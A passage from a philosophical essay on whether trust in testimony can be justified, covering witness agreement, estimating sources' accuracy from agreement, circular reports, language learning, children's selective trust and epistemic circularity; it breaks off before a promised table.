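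Shogenji claims only that trust is justifiable from evidence the hearer has, and there are respectable arguments that this is enough. Stephen Schiffer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argues that whether one belief rests on another depends on which beliefs sustain which, not on what goes through the believer's mind. Robert Audi likewise holds that people believe testimony directly but are justified by other beliefs that they could have used to support it. Van Cleve, however, thinks that children who believe nearly everything they hear are justified in a practical sense but not an epistemic one.

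It is also doubtful that she still has the evidence. The Maine argument starts from the fact that people made certain reports, yet most adults couldn't say who told them where the local trains come from. But a woman who has never followed the line to its end can easily infer that somebody told her. Most adults have also forgotten most of the times a report turned out to be true. She can't recall two hundred separate mornings, but she does remember that the train usually came at the time printed in the timetable, and she knows this from standing on the platform.

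Having the evidence may still not be enough to justify trust in testimony, because many philosophers hold that a belief is justified only if the person holds it *because* of her evidence. Suppose two sisters have seen the same expectations come true. One would have grown suspicious if trains had failed to appear and addresses had turned out wrong, while the other would have gone on believing everyone. Both have equal grounds for trust, but only the first sister's trust depends on testimony's track record.

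Most people are probably more like the first sister. Adler argues in his earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia that people act on what others tell them, so if much of it were false, their plans would keep failing and they would presumably become less willing to believe it. Smith's claim that remembered experience always plays some part in accepting testimony suggests the same. But Adler adds that people need so much information from others that they might go on using testimony even if it failed far more often, though with less confidence or only for things they could not do without. A traveller who has been given wrong directions twice in a strange city will probably still ask a third person, but she may trust the answer less and check it with someone else sooner.

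## Can agreement between sources replace an outside check?

A traveller looking for the station will feel surer of the route if two strangers at opposite ends of a street both send her left at the bridge, even if she knows nothing about either of them and has never seen the station. She needs only hearing and memory to compare their answers, so the strict rules allow it. She can also compare reports on subjects she could never check directly, such as Hannibal's elephants. If agreement alone could show that sources are reliable, she would hardly need direct checks.

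### Witnesses who tell the same story

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made the classic case for agreement in 1946, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Lewis imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report may count for little alone, but there are so many false stories a witness could tell that several witnesses are very unlikely to tell the same one by chance, and truth-telling explains their agreement much better.

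Lewis added that agreement has no effect unless each report has some credibility of its own. *Can we trust our memories?* (Shogenji 2004) calls this condition Lewis's negative thesis. Laurence BonJour rejected it in 1985, when he was defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together and that none is justified by itself. He replied that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He thought that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish that they were telling the truth, even if they were habitual liars.

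### Ten suspects

Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, tests the dispute on a crime with ten suspects, each equally likely to be guilty. Several witnesses come forward and, without consulting one another, all accuse Smith. Suppose that each witness is either a truth-teller, who names the culprit, or a liar, who picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. After n accusations, the odds that Smith is guilty are

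odds before × [P(accusation | guilty) / P(accusation | innocent)]ⁿ

The odds before are 1 to 9. The table shows the probability that Smith is guilty for three kinds of witness.

| Chance that each witness is a truth-teller | After 1 accusation | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.98% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 56% | 86% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

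The bottom row shows the main objection to BonJour. A witness with a 10% chance of being a truth-teller accuses Smith 10% of the time if he is guilty. If he is innocent, she lies 90% of the time and names him in one of every nine lies, so she still accuses him 10% of the time. The fraction in the formula is therefore 1, and multiplying it by itself leaves it at 1, so even twenty such witnesses would not change the probability that Smith is guilty. Michael Huemer proved this for two witnesses in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002.

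Many people find the result hard to believe, because twenty liars would so rarely name the same innocent person. Shogenji answers this in *Justification by Coherence from Scratch* (2005), which Roche quotes. Three liars would all pick an innocent Smith only one time in 729. But when each witness is nine times more likely to be a liar than a truth-teller, three liars are also 729 times more likely than three truth-tellers, and the two improbabilities cancel. So Shogenji agrees with Lewis about witnesses with no credibility.

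The table also shows why BonJour's claim seemed right. In the middle row, a single accusation is four times as likely to be false as true, yet five of them make Smith's guilt 86% likely. Roche thinks this is all BonJour meant. For Roche, a report lacks credibility when it is no more likely to be true than false, whereas for Olsson it lacks credibility when it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Roche's definition non-standard and questions whether BonJour held it. Whatever BonJour meant, the arithmetic shows that witnesses can be wrong most of the time and still make a strong case together.

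### A hearer who doubts everyone at once

A hearer who knows nothing about the witnesses might give each a 50% chance of being a truth-teller. This puts her in the top row, where agreement quickly persuades her. Olsson objects that she has already given the witnesses some credit, since one accusation raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%. That is true, but she has given them very little. As with the starting probability for the credibility hypothesis, she has only declined to assume that they are worthless.

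Agreement can help even without that credit if she is unsure whether the witnesses as a group are honest. Suppose she arrives in a town where either everyone tells the truth or everyone lies, and she thinks there is only a 10% chance that they are honest. After one accusation, the probability that Smith is guilty is still 10%, as in the bottom row. But two matching accusations raise it to 50%, three to 90% and four to almost 99%. Truth-tellers always agree, while liars choosing among nine innocent people rarely do, so each match is evidence that the town is honest.

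The proof against BonJour does not cover this case, because it assumes that once we fix whether Smith is guilty, one witness's report is no evidence of what the next will say. That assumption fails in this town. If Smith is guilty, a witness who accuses him must be a truth-teller, so the others will accuse him too. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, Huemer (2011) withdrew his earlier objection for a related reason. Coherentists need only say that, after the first witness has made a claim, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the second witness is certain to agree if Smith is guilty, and has a one-in-nine chance of agreeing if he is innocent.

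Huemer noticed that if single reports are worthless but matching ones are evidence of guilt, then two witnesses who both fail to accuse Smith also make his guilt more probable. In the town example, the probability rises from 10% to about 11%. Huemer thinks coherentists would not want this consequence, and he avoids it by redefining a worthless single report as one that adds nothing when the other witness does not back it up. In this example, though, the consequence makes sense, because the witnesses are probably liars and liars avoid naming the culprit.

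The town is a fair model for someone who doubts testimony in general, since she doubts everyone at once. It makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it usually is, because real communities contain both honest and dishonest people. But real stories also have more detail, which makes agreement more telling. Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the proofs against BonJour do not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. If both accusers mention a green umbrella lying by the door, they have probably both seen the room.

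Philosophers have tried to measure how striking a match between reports is. Shogenji's measure for two reports is the probability that both are true, divided by the product of their separate probabilities. Two witnesses who both name Smith score 10, while two who say only that it was Smith, Jones or Brown score about 3.3. In *Coherence reasoning and reliability*, Schubert studies when a higher score means more reliable witnesses, for any number of witnesses who give equivalent reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schubert also proved that no measure guarantees this in every case.

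### Accuracy from agreement alone

With enough reports, the hearer no longer has to start with an opinion of the witnesses, because she can estimate how accurate they are from how often they agree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to do this when several doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows who was right. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority view, and works out how often each doctor departs from it. It then gives more weight to the doctors who depart from it less, revises the guess, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

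The simplest version needs only algebra. Suppose that two sources answer the same yes-or-no questions with accuracies a and b, and that their errors are independent, so that one source is no more likely to be wrong on questions that the other gets wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which we can rearrange as

2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

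The rate at which two sources agree does not determine how accurate each one is. If they agree 74% of the time, they could be 90% and 80% accurate, or one could be perfect and the other 74% accurate. A third source adds one unknown but two more rates of agreement, which makes three equations for three unknowns.

Suppose three guidebooks state whether each of 1,000 small museums opens on Mondays. A traveller who has visited none of the museums can still compare the books.

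| Guidebooks | Rate of agreement (A) | 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 0.62 | 0.24 |

To find the first book's accuracy, she multiplies the two figures that involve it and divides by the third: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This is the square of 2a − 1, so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and the first book is 90% accurate. The same method gives 80% and 70% for the other two, so she has worked out the accuracy of all three without visiting a museum or taking any book's claims on trust.

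She does need plenty of questions. With 100 museums, the agreement rate between the second and third books could easily be off by four percentage points by chance, and if it had been 58% instead of 62%, her estimate of the first book's accuracy would have been 99%. She also has to assume that each book is as accurate about museums that open on Mondays as about those that close. Dawid and Skene avoid this assumption by estimating a separate error rate for each true answer. Hui and Walter (1980) later adapted the approach to evaluate medical tests when no perfect test exists, and Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used agreement rates to estimate the accuracy of computer programs.

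### The mirror solution

The number 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8. With the negative root, the three guidebooks are 10%, 20% and 30% accurate. These figures fit the traveller's evidence equally well, because if every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right, the books would still agree on the same museums. More museums or guidebooks would not help. We need information from outside the reports to choose between the solutions. Dawid and Skene's method usually finds the favourable one if it starts from the majority view, but this amounts to assuming that the majority is usually right.

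The traveller could assume that the books are right more often than a coin toss would be. This is much weaker than assuming that they are reliable, and it is usually sensible. A book that was wrong about nine museums in ten would contain as much information as one that was right about nine in ten, and its author would have had to make an effort to get so many wrong. But sources can also do worse than chance without trying. When people are asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, most of those who say yes are making the same honest mistake. And if the traveller has misread the key, and takes the symbol for "closed" to mean "open", even excellent guidebooks will look to her like the mirror solution.

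She could also visit a museum herself. Suppose she picks one at random from those that all three books list as open on Mondays, and finds it open. The probability that all three books are correct is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 on the favourable solution and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 on the mirror solution, so this one visit favours the first by 84 to 1. She still needs an outside check, but agreement between the books has reduced the number of checks from hundreds to one or two.

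Agreement between sources gives her a new answer to her brother, who says that people are reliable only where someone can check them. If half of what people say about uncheckable matters is false, and their errors are independent, two of them should agree on only half of the yes-or-no questions. If each is right 95% of the time, they should agree on about 90%. She can count agreements about ancient history as easily as agreements about museums. If historians nearly always agree, then either they are nearly always right, which contradicts her brother, or they are nearly always wrong, which is hard to believe. Her brother does have one good reply, which is that the historians' errors may not be independent, because they have all read Livy.

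### Five newspapers and one agency

Newspapers often print reports from a news agency. Suppose five of them announce a minister's resignation, each is right about such things 70% of the time, and the reader began with even odds. If the newspapers investigated independently, the probability that the minister has resigned is now 98.6%. If all five copied one agency that is right 70% of the time, the probability is 70%, because the reader has received one report printed five times.

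Copying also distorts estimates of accuracy. Suppose two newspapers always copy that agency, while a third does its own reporting and is right 90% of the time. The first two agree with each other on every question and with the third on 66% of questions. If we put these rates into the equations, we get an accuracy of 100% for the two that copy and 66% for the third, even though the third is the most accurate.

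With a fourth newspaper, she could sometimes detect the problem. Four sources give six rates of agreement but have only four accuracies, so the equations will normally be inconsistent if two of the sources are copying, but not if all four copy the agency in the same way. If each newspaper reproduces the agency's answer 95% of the time and otherwise makes a random slip, the rates of agreement will fit the equations perfectly and yield an accuracy of 95% for every newspaper, when the true figure is 68%. The calculation measures how faithfully the newspapers follow their shared source, which here is the agency. For historians, it may be Livy or a mistaken textbook that they all used as students.

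Sources can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Roche points out that if every witness had a strong motive to accuse Smith and no motive to accuse anyone else, their agreement would be unsurprising even if they had never met. So to establish that her sources are independent, the traveller would have to know why each might go wrong, not just that nobody conferred.

She also can't tell from what the reports claim whether they are independent. Huemer compares two witnesses who each assert something independently with one witness who asserts it twice. The claims are identical in both cases, but only the first case gives her more reason to believe them. She may spot copying when two newspapers share a misprint or an odd turn of phrase. Otherwise she usually has to take an editor's or a journalist's word for where each paper got its story. She can judge this better for the strangers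 at opposite ends of the street, since she picked them herself and could see that they had no chance to talk.

### When the hearer's own report comes back

The shared source can even be the hearer. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 60% chance that a ferry runs on Sundays. She tells a hotel clerk that one probably does, and the clerk repeats this to a waiter. The waiter, who doesn't know where the claim started, then tells her that there is a Sunday ferry. She has found him right nine times in ten, so she raises her estimate to 93%. But if neither the clerk nor the waiter added any information, she has only heard her own guess again, and her estimate should still be 60%.

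Wright (2016) uses cases like this in *Circular testimony* to argue against internalism about testimony, the view that a hearer's own reasons determine whether her belief is justified. The traveller's reasons for trusting the waiter are excellent, and they would be the same if he had read the timetable. Yet his remark does not seem to give her the same justification in both cases. Wright concludes that an account based only on the hearer's reasons is incomplete.

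The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on testimony lists this as a separate circularity worry from the regress of checkers. In the regress, the circle runs through the hearer's own reasons, so she could in principle discover it by asking herself why she trusts each person. The ferry report, however, circulated outside her head. Even if she had built her trust in the waiter entirely from direct checks, as a strict reductionist would wish, she could still be misled about how much support she has.

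Internalists can reply that the traveller has made no mistake in reasoning. Egeland, in *Epistemic internalism and testimonial justification*, defends internalism with the example of two schoolboys, Barry and Larry, whose teachers seem equally trustworthy and teach the same things. What the teachers say is nearly always true in Barry's environment but usually false in Larry's. Egeland holds that the boys are equally justified, although only Barry gets much knowledge. By the same reasoning, the traveller would be justified in her 93%, and the report's history would affect only whether she knew that the ferry runs.

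This is a reasonable use of the word "justified", and it would explain why nobody blames her, but it does not make the ferry any more likely to run. Someone who relies on agreement wants to know how much evidence there is, and for that she needs the report's history, whatever she decides to call justified. If the clerk had looked up the ferry before repeating what she said, the waiter's remark would have been strong evidence. She can ask the waiter how he knows, but he may remember only that someone at the hotel told him.

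## Does understanding a language already give evidence that speakers are truthful?

The traveller has to understand the waiter's words before she can ask whether he is right that a ferry runs on Sundays. Some anti-reductionists argue that she could have learned what the words mean only by trusting people. If speakers didn't mostly tell the truth, they say, nobody could work out what words meant, so anyone who understands testimony has already assumed that it is generally true. Shogenji calls this the transcendental argument, meaning that it argues something must be true because something familiar, here understanding speech, would otherwise be impossible. The argument would be a problem even for a hearer with unlimited time to check testimony.

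### Coady's Martians

Hume held that only experience connects reports with facts. Coady replied that, if so, people might have found no connection at all, and he imagined Martians in this condition. They seem to have names for the things around them, and they address sentences to one another about things out of sight. But human observers, who can see more of the landscape, find that these sentences are false. Coady asks what reason we would have "for believing that they even had the practice of reporting" (quoted in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry).

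Suppose we have translated a Martian's sound as "there is water behind the hill", but there never is any. After a hundred dry hills, we would probably suspect our translation, or doubt that the sound was a report at all. So nobody could discover that testimony is generally false, because the discovery would remove the reason for calling it testimony. According to Pigden's review of Coady's *Testimony*, Coady adds that experience can confirm a conjecture only if experience could also have refuted it. If he is right, the general truth of testimony was never an open question that Hume could settle by observation.

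Donald Davidson gave a broader reason for the same conclusion. Someone who encounters a completely unfamiliar language doesn't know what its speakers believe or what their words mean, and she can't work out either without assuming something about the other. Under Davidson's principle of charity, she treats the speakers as rational, with beliefs mostly like her own and, more disputably, mostly true. On his view she has no choice about this, and *Charity Goes Deep* starts from that claim.

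Adler thinks Hume can accept some of this. Nobody could work out by thought alone that private swimming pools go with wealth, but people would soon stop building them if there were no wealth to pay for them. Similarly, people might give up reporting things to one another if the reports were mostly false. The practice would then depend on reports being mostly true, but hearers would still need experience to learn that they are.

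### Learning that "amer" means bitter

Shogenji answers the argument with an example adapted from Leslie Stevenson. A hearer wants to know whether "amer" means bitter. Stevenson thought she could find out only by noticing that people fairly reliably say it when they taste things she also finds bitter. Noticing this, Stevenson argued, commits her to thinking such remarks are likely to be true. Shogenji replies that she need only hypothesize that speakers are truthful, as with the snow on the train. She supposes both that "amer" means bitter and that speakers are generally truthful, then listens to what they say when they taste things. If they keep saying "amer" when they taste bitter things, that supports both parts of her hypothesis together. If speakers aren't truthful, no translation will work, and she will have to give up.

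A code-breaker is in a similar position. She can try a key on an intercepted string of letters without presuming that the string is a message. If a short key turns the whole string into sensible text, she learns both that the key is right and that the string was a message.

Shogenji therefore agrees with Coady that testimony without general credibility makes no sense, but he doesn't think this counts against reductionism. In his view, the observations that let someone understand Martian are also her evidence for trusting Martians.

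He explains the case of strangers in the same way. The traveller has never heard the passer-by speak, so she can't learn from him alone that his "left" means left. She supposes that people who share a vocabulary and grammar mostly share meanings too, and this hypothesis gains support whenever it helps her make sense of someone new. A few exceptions, such as people who misuse "arthritis", don't refute it.

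### What a match proves

Shogenji's probability formula is correct, but it shows only that the *pair* of claims becomes more probable, so the tacking problem can still arise. To see how the probability of truthfulness alone changes, suppose that "amer" is equally likely to mean bitter or sweet, and that the speaker is equally likely to be truthful or a babbler who says "amer" at random for half of all samples. The hearer gives the speaker one bitter sample after another, and he says "amer" each time.

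| Matches | "Amer" means bitter and he is truthful | "Amer" means bitter | He is truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% | 67% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The first match doubles the probability that he is truthful and "amer" means bitter, but it doesn't change the overall probability that he is truthful. Since she didn't know what the word meant, a truthful speaker was no more likely than a babbler to say it over a bitter sample. The match only rules out the possibility that he is truthful and the word means sweet. After that, a truthful speaker will always say "amer" over bitter samples, while a babbler has an even chance of saying it each time, so every further match is evidence that he is truthful.

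The argument therefore needs the further assumption that, averaged over everything the word might mean, what she hears is more probable if speakers are truthful than if they aren't. Whether this is true depends on which meanings she takes seriously and how she expects untruthful people to talk.

Suppose she gives the speaker ten samples, some bitter and some sweet, and treats every possible way of sorting them as an equally likely meaning of "amer". There are 1,024 ways, and exactly one makes all his remarks true. A truthful speaker and the babbler then each had one chance in 1,024 of producing this pattern. However regular his remarks are, they give her no evidence of truthfulness, because any series of remarks would be true in some language. For his remarks to count as evidence, she has to expect words to stand for fairly simple qualities that people notice. A code-breaker has to prefer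 short keys for the same reason, since with a key as long as the message, she could turn any string of letters into any sentence of the same length. Shogenji's ground rules allow this preference for simplicity.

A consistent liar is harder to rule out. Suppose "amer" means sweet and the speaker always says the opposite of what he thinks. He will call every bitter sample "amer", just as an honest speaker would if the word meant bitter. We can't tell these explanations apart, however many samples we give him.

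Davidson's followers have a good answer if the liars are a whole community. If everyone has always used "amer" for bitter things and never for sweet ones, it is hard to see what could make the word mean sweet. The supposed liars would be telling the truth in a language where "amer" means bitter. A single person can lie because other people's usage fixes the word's meaning, but the hearer can use that same usage to catch him. So for words like "amer", she can reasonably set consistent liars aside. People who are honest about tastes but unreliable about other things are a bigger problem for her.

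### Cups, dogs and news

Even if most of what people believe must be true, it doesn't follow that most of what they say is. Adler points out that charity protects beliefs which Davidson himself called "too dull, trite, or familiar to stand notice". Adler's examples include the beliefs that there is an earth and that bacteria do not study physics. People rarely say such things. They speak because they think they have something to tell, so their testimony comes from beliefs that are more likely to be false. Suppose a man has 10,000 beliefs, 99% of them true, and tells people only the 200 he thinks are worth mentioning. If all 100 of his false beliefs are among those 200, half of what he tells people will be false.

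Adler does find some use for the dull beliefs. Hearers won't readily accept a report that clashes with them, so speakers have little to gain from making one. But a report can fit with everything the traveller believes and still be wrong, as the ferry report might be.

A parent who teaches a child the word "cup" is usually holding one. The child can see it, the parent gains nothing by misnaming it, and a mistake would be obvious at once. The same is true of "dog", "hot" and "bitter". Learning these words gives the child many successful checks, but only on the easiest claims anyone makes. These checks don't distinguish the hypothesis that speakers are reliable everywhere from the one the traveller's brother prefers, that they are reliable only where they can be checked.

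To learn what "yesterday" means, a child has to hear true remarks about events she remembers, and to learn "tomorrow" she has to hear her parents mention some plans that they then carry out. But she doesn't need to hear any true remarks about ancient history to understand "Hannibal took elephants over the Alps". She can learn "elephant" from a picture and "over" from seeing a ball go over a fence, and she can understand a new sentence made from such words whether it is true or false.

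This also limits what the Martian example can prove. If everything the Martians said about absent things were false, we might doubt that they were reporting anything. If only half of it were false, we could still translate their language using what they said about things in front of them. Pigden gives the example of a community that habitually lies to outsiders about its religion. Anthropologists understand the lies, and those who discover the real beliefs understand those too, although Pigden supposes that the real beliefs are also false. He reports that Coady requires truthfulness about what people can observe, but not about what he calls the theoretical and the occult.

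*Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* goes further and suggests that communication requires beliefs to be generally correct rather than true. The distinction is fine, but something like it seems to hold for the word "sunrise". People who thought the sun went round the earth easily taught their children the word, because they agreed about when to use it.

So learning a language gives the traveller evidence for trusting its speakers, and more of it than Coady's complaint about missing fieldwork suggests. The evidence concerns everyday matters that speaker and hearer can both observe. The waiter's report of a Sunday ferry is fairly similar to these, but the doctor's opinion of the traveller's mole is very different.

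### Do young children have the evidence?

Shogenji uses his account of language to answer the objection that three-year-olds learn from parents they have not checked. A child who can understand her parents has already compared many of their words with what she saw, and parents make this easy by naming things she is looking at. He argues that by the time she can understand testimony, she has enough evidence to justify trusting it. This is plausible for claims about things she can see, such as "your cup is on the table", but less so for claims about things she can't, such as "germs make you ill".

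He also answers philosophers who say that she must believe *because* of her evidence. He argues that she can believe what people tell her only if she understands it, and she understands it only because of those early comparisons, so the evidence is among the causes of her belief. But this seems to be the wrong kind of cause. If a cousin tells her there's a wolf in the cupboard, the same comparisons explain why she understands him, whether or not she believes him. To find out whether her trust depends on evidence, we need to know whether it changes when speakers get things wrong.

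Psychologists have tested this since the early 2000s. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) showed three- and four-year-olds two speakers, one who named things correctly and one who didn't. The speakers then offered names for objects the children had never seen. Children who had consistently identified the reliable or the unreliable speaker then preferred the reliable speaker's names.

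Few speakers outside laboratories are always right or always wrong, so *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) varied how often each speaker erred. Its two experiments tested 41 and 57 children aged three and four. In each film, two women named four familiar objects, sometimes wrongly, such as by calling a brush a plate. The women then gave conflicting invented names to four unfamiliar objects. For example, one called a sprinkler attachment a "dax" and the other called it a "wug". The table shows how often children chose the more accurate woman's name for the object, where guessing would give 50%.

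| Accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (first experiment) | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

The four-year-olds did better than chance in every row, but the three-year-olds did so only in the top two, where one woman had made no mistakes. The three-year-olds did not reliably prefer someone who was right three times out of four to someone who was never right, as they should have if they gave credit for correct answers. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that three-year-olds trust everyone by default and stop trusting anyone who makes a single mistake. That is close to Reid's view that trust comes first and experience restrains it. The four-year-olds may also start from trust, but they seem to track how many errors someone makes, or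 perhaps the proportion.

The children clearly had evidence about the speakers, since only six of the 98 ever sided with a woman who misnamed an object when the other had named it correctly. Using that evidence was harder. When the women were 75% and 25% accurate, three-year-olds correctly answered 68% of the questions about who was good at naming things, but then followed the more accurate woman only 51% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues had not expected the 68% result and could not explain it.

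The children also didn't seem to need much understanding of why people make mistakes. Eighteen children in the first experiment failed every question about false belief, such as what a friend would expect to find in a crayon box that held candles. They still averaged 19.7 out of 30 on the questions about the speakers, where guessing would give 15. The false-belief test was hard, though, so some of them may have understood more than they showed.

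Later reviews confirm the general pattern. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2019) combined 51 studies of children aged three to six and found a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable speaker, stronger at four than at three. In some of the studies, children had to choose between a knowledgeable but unpleasant speaker and a nicer one who knew less. Children aged four to six preferred the knowledgeable speaker, but three-year-olds showed no such preference. *Children's Selective Trust* (Tong, Wang and Li, 2019) puts the typical effect of a speaker's past accuracy on whose answer children accept at about 0.6 standard deviations for three-year-olds and almost 1 for four-year-olds.

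Two-year-olds are a better test of the objection because they have had less time to gather evidence. *Right and righteous* (2013) includes a study of 104 children aged two to five, in which even the youngest reliably accepted true statements and rejected false ones. But in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024) found no sign that 24-month-olds preferred an accurate speaker, even when the researchers tracked the children's eyes instead of asking them to choose. The toddlers could learn new words in similar tasks that didn't require them to judge anyone's reliability. In earlier studies, children of 18 to 24 months had learned words less well from someone who misnamed things, but Schmid and colleagues point out that an adult who calls a dog an apple may simply have unsettled them. So children seem able to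 recognise a false statement before they start to trust the speaker less for making it.

By three, children also have some sense that reliability depends on the task. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe an experiment in which children met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at mending them. The children went to the namer to learn what a toy was called and to the mender when a toy was broken. These children, at least, did not treat skill at naming as a sign of skill at everything, although Hermes and colleagues also report that young children expect nice people to be clever.

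Nearly all of this evidence concerns choices between two speakers who disagree. The philosophical objection concerns a child who hears a single claim from one parent, and the findings about that situation are less favourable to reductionism. Schmid and colleagues cite two studies in which preschoolers met an accurate and an inaccurate speaker, then accepted a new word from either one when nobody contradicted it. *Living in a digital ecology* found that three- and four-year-olds trusted robots and voice assistants according to their past accuracy, but generally trusted humans even after the humans had made mistakes. A reductionist can still say that children's trust in people is justifiable, since they have seen people name so many things correctly. But the claim that children trust people because of that record is harder to defend when seeing a run of mistakes makes so little difference to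 their trust.

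## Is the circle any worse than the one for perception and memory?

Nobody expects a three-year-old to test her eyesight before she believes there is a cup on the table. Even an adult couldn't run such a test without using her senses. If people may believe their eyes without independent proof that eyes are reliable, perhaps they may believe each other without such proof too. Shogenji takes perception and memory for granted as a ground rule, and an anti-reductionist can fairly ask why testimony doesn't get the same treatment.

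### A goldfinch at the window

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. Suppose a man looks out of his kitchen window and believes that he sees a goldfinch. A friend can look too, but she would be using her eyes to check his. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph, or at the machine that reads it. Alston also imagines an ecology so advanced that scientists could work out where the goldfinch must be, as astronomers located Neptune before seeing it, but they would still have built that science on observations.

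Less direct arguments for the reliability of the senses are also circular. People who rely on their senses make successful predictions, and different observers usually agree, which would be odd if the senses were unreliable. But people have to look to find out whether a prediction came true, and listen to find out whether others agree with them. Memory is no easier to check. Someone who remembers leaving her keys in a drawer can open the drawer, but when she sees the keys, she has to rely on memory to know what she was checking.

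Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly all basic. He doesn't list testimony, though Reid did. If Coady is right that nobody can support testimony without relying on it, testimony is basic too, like perception. If Shogenji is right that snow on the roof of a train can support testimony, then testimony has some outside support, which perception lacks. Either way, the circle is no worse for testimony than for perception.

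A reductionist can accept this and still defend a stricter standard for testimony. A hearer has to perceive words before she can believe them, so testimony can go wrong in every way that perception can, and in others. Demanding an outside check on perception is also pointless because nobody could carry one out, but a hearer who doubts that there is milk in the fridge can open the door. It isn't arbitrary to ask for evidence where some is available. But this defence is much weaker for Hannibal's elephants or the mole on the traveller's shoulder. In those cases the hearer can't make the check that the strict standard requires, and requiring an impossible check is what seemed unreasonable for perception.

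### Circular without assuming the conclusion

An argument that includes its conclusion among its premises can't support that conclusion, because anyone who accepts the premises has already accepted it. Alston calls this logical circularity and distinguishes it from epistemic circularity. Suppose someone checks a large sample of her perceptual beliefs, finds that 97% were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. Her argument is epistemically circular because she used perception to find out which beliefs were true, even though "perception is reliable" isn't one of her premises.

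Alston argues that a circular argument of this kind can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her whenever it looks that way and she has no reason for doubt. She then doesn't need a justified belief that her eyes are reliable before she can be justified in each item on her list, and she can reason from the list to the reliability of perception. Alston argues that requiring the belief about reliability first would lead to an endless regress. If an experience can't justify a belief without a second belief about how reliable such experiences are, the two together should need a third belief about how reliable that combination is, and so on.

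The argument won't persuade someone who really doubts her senses, because she will reject the items on the list. It may reassure someone who relies on her senses every day but has begun to wonder whether she has adequate reasons to. But Alston thinks that if she goes on to demand proof that every step is justified, she will soon have to use the reliability of perception as a premise, which will make her argument logically circular.

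All this applies to testimony too if hearers may believe what people tell them without first showing that people are reliable. A hearer could then mark everything she had been told as true because she believed it, and conclude that testimony is reliable, which seems much too easy.

### The driver who trusts her gauge

Jonathan Vogel made the same complaint in 2000 with the example of Roxanne, who believes whatever the fuel gauge in her car shows. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has no evidence about that either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out her reasoning, which runs as follows:

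1. The gauge reads "full". (She sees this.)
2. The tank is full. (She believes the gauge.)
3. So the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. She repeats these steps on many days, with various readings, and finds the gauge right every time.
5. Therefore the gauge is reliable.

Vogel was criticizing reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and gauge are both reliable, so she is justified in the first two steps. The third follows from them, and she reaches the conclusion by induction, which is also a reliable process. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she has learned that her gauge is reliable without ever checking the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Richard Fumerton described attempts to justify perception by perception as "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity".

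Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* shows that the problem doesn't depend on induction. If Roxanne knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she needs only one reading to conclude that it is reliable.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, treats the gauge as a source of testimony and concludes that anti-reductionists, who let a hearer believe a source of unknown reliability, have to explain where Roxanne goes wrong. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, she can hardly keep an open mind about whether a gauge that reads "full" is right. If she is justified in believing that the gauge was right ten times out of ten, it would be strange to tell her to suspend judgement about its reliability. Barnett thinks that she goes wrong at the start, by trusting the gauge. With some qualifications, he holds that nobody should trust a questionable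 source on any subject, including its own reliability.

### A newspaper that marks its own work

Suppose a woman subscribes to a newspaper that she has never checked. On Monday it reports that the north bridge has closed for repairs. She believes the report, compares it with what she now believes about the bridge, and marks it correct. She does the same with every report and, after 300, has marked them all correct, as she would have if the newspaper had invented every story. If these had been real checks on a random sample of its reports, she could have put its error rate below about 1%.

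She could do better without leaving the house. Suppose exactly one of the town's three bridges has closed, and the newspaper runs separate articles on Monday and Thursday, each naming one bridge as closed. An accurate newspaper names the right bridge 95% of the time, with independent errors. A careless hoaxer picks a bridge at random for each article, while a careful hoaxer picks one at random and names it in both. The table shows how often each newspaper would pass three checks.

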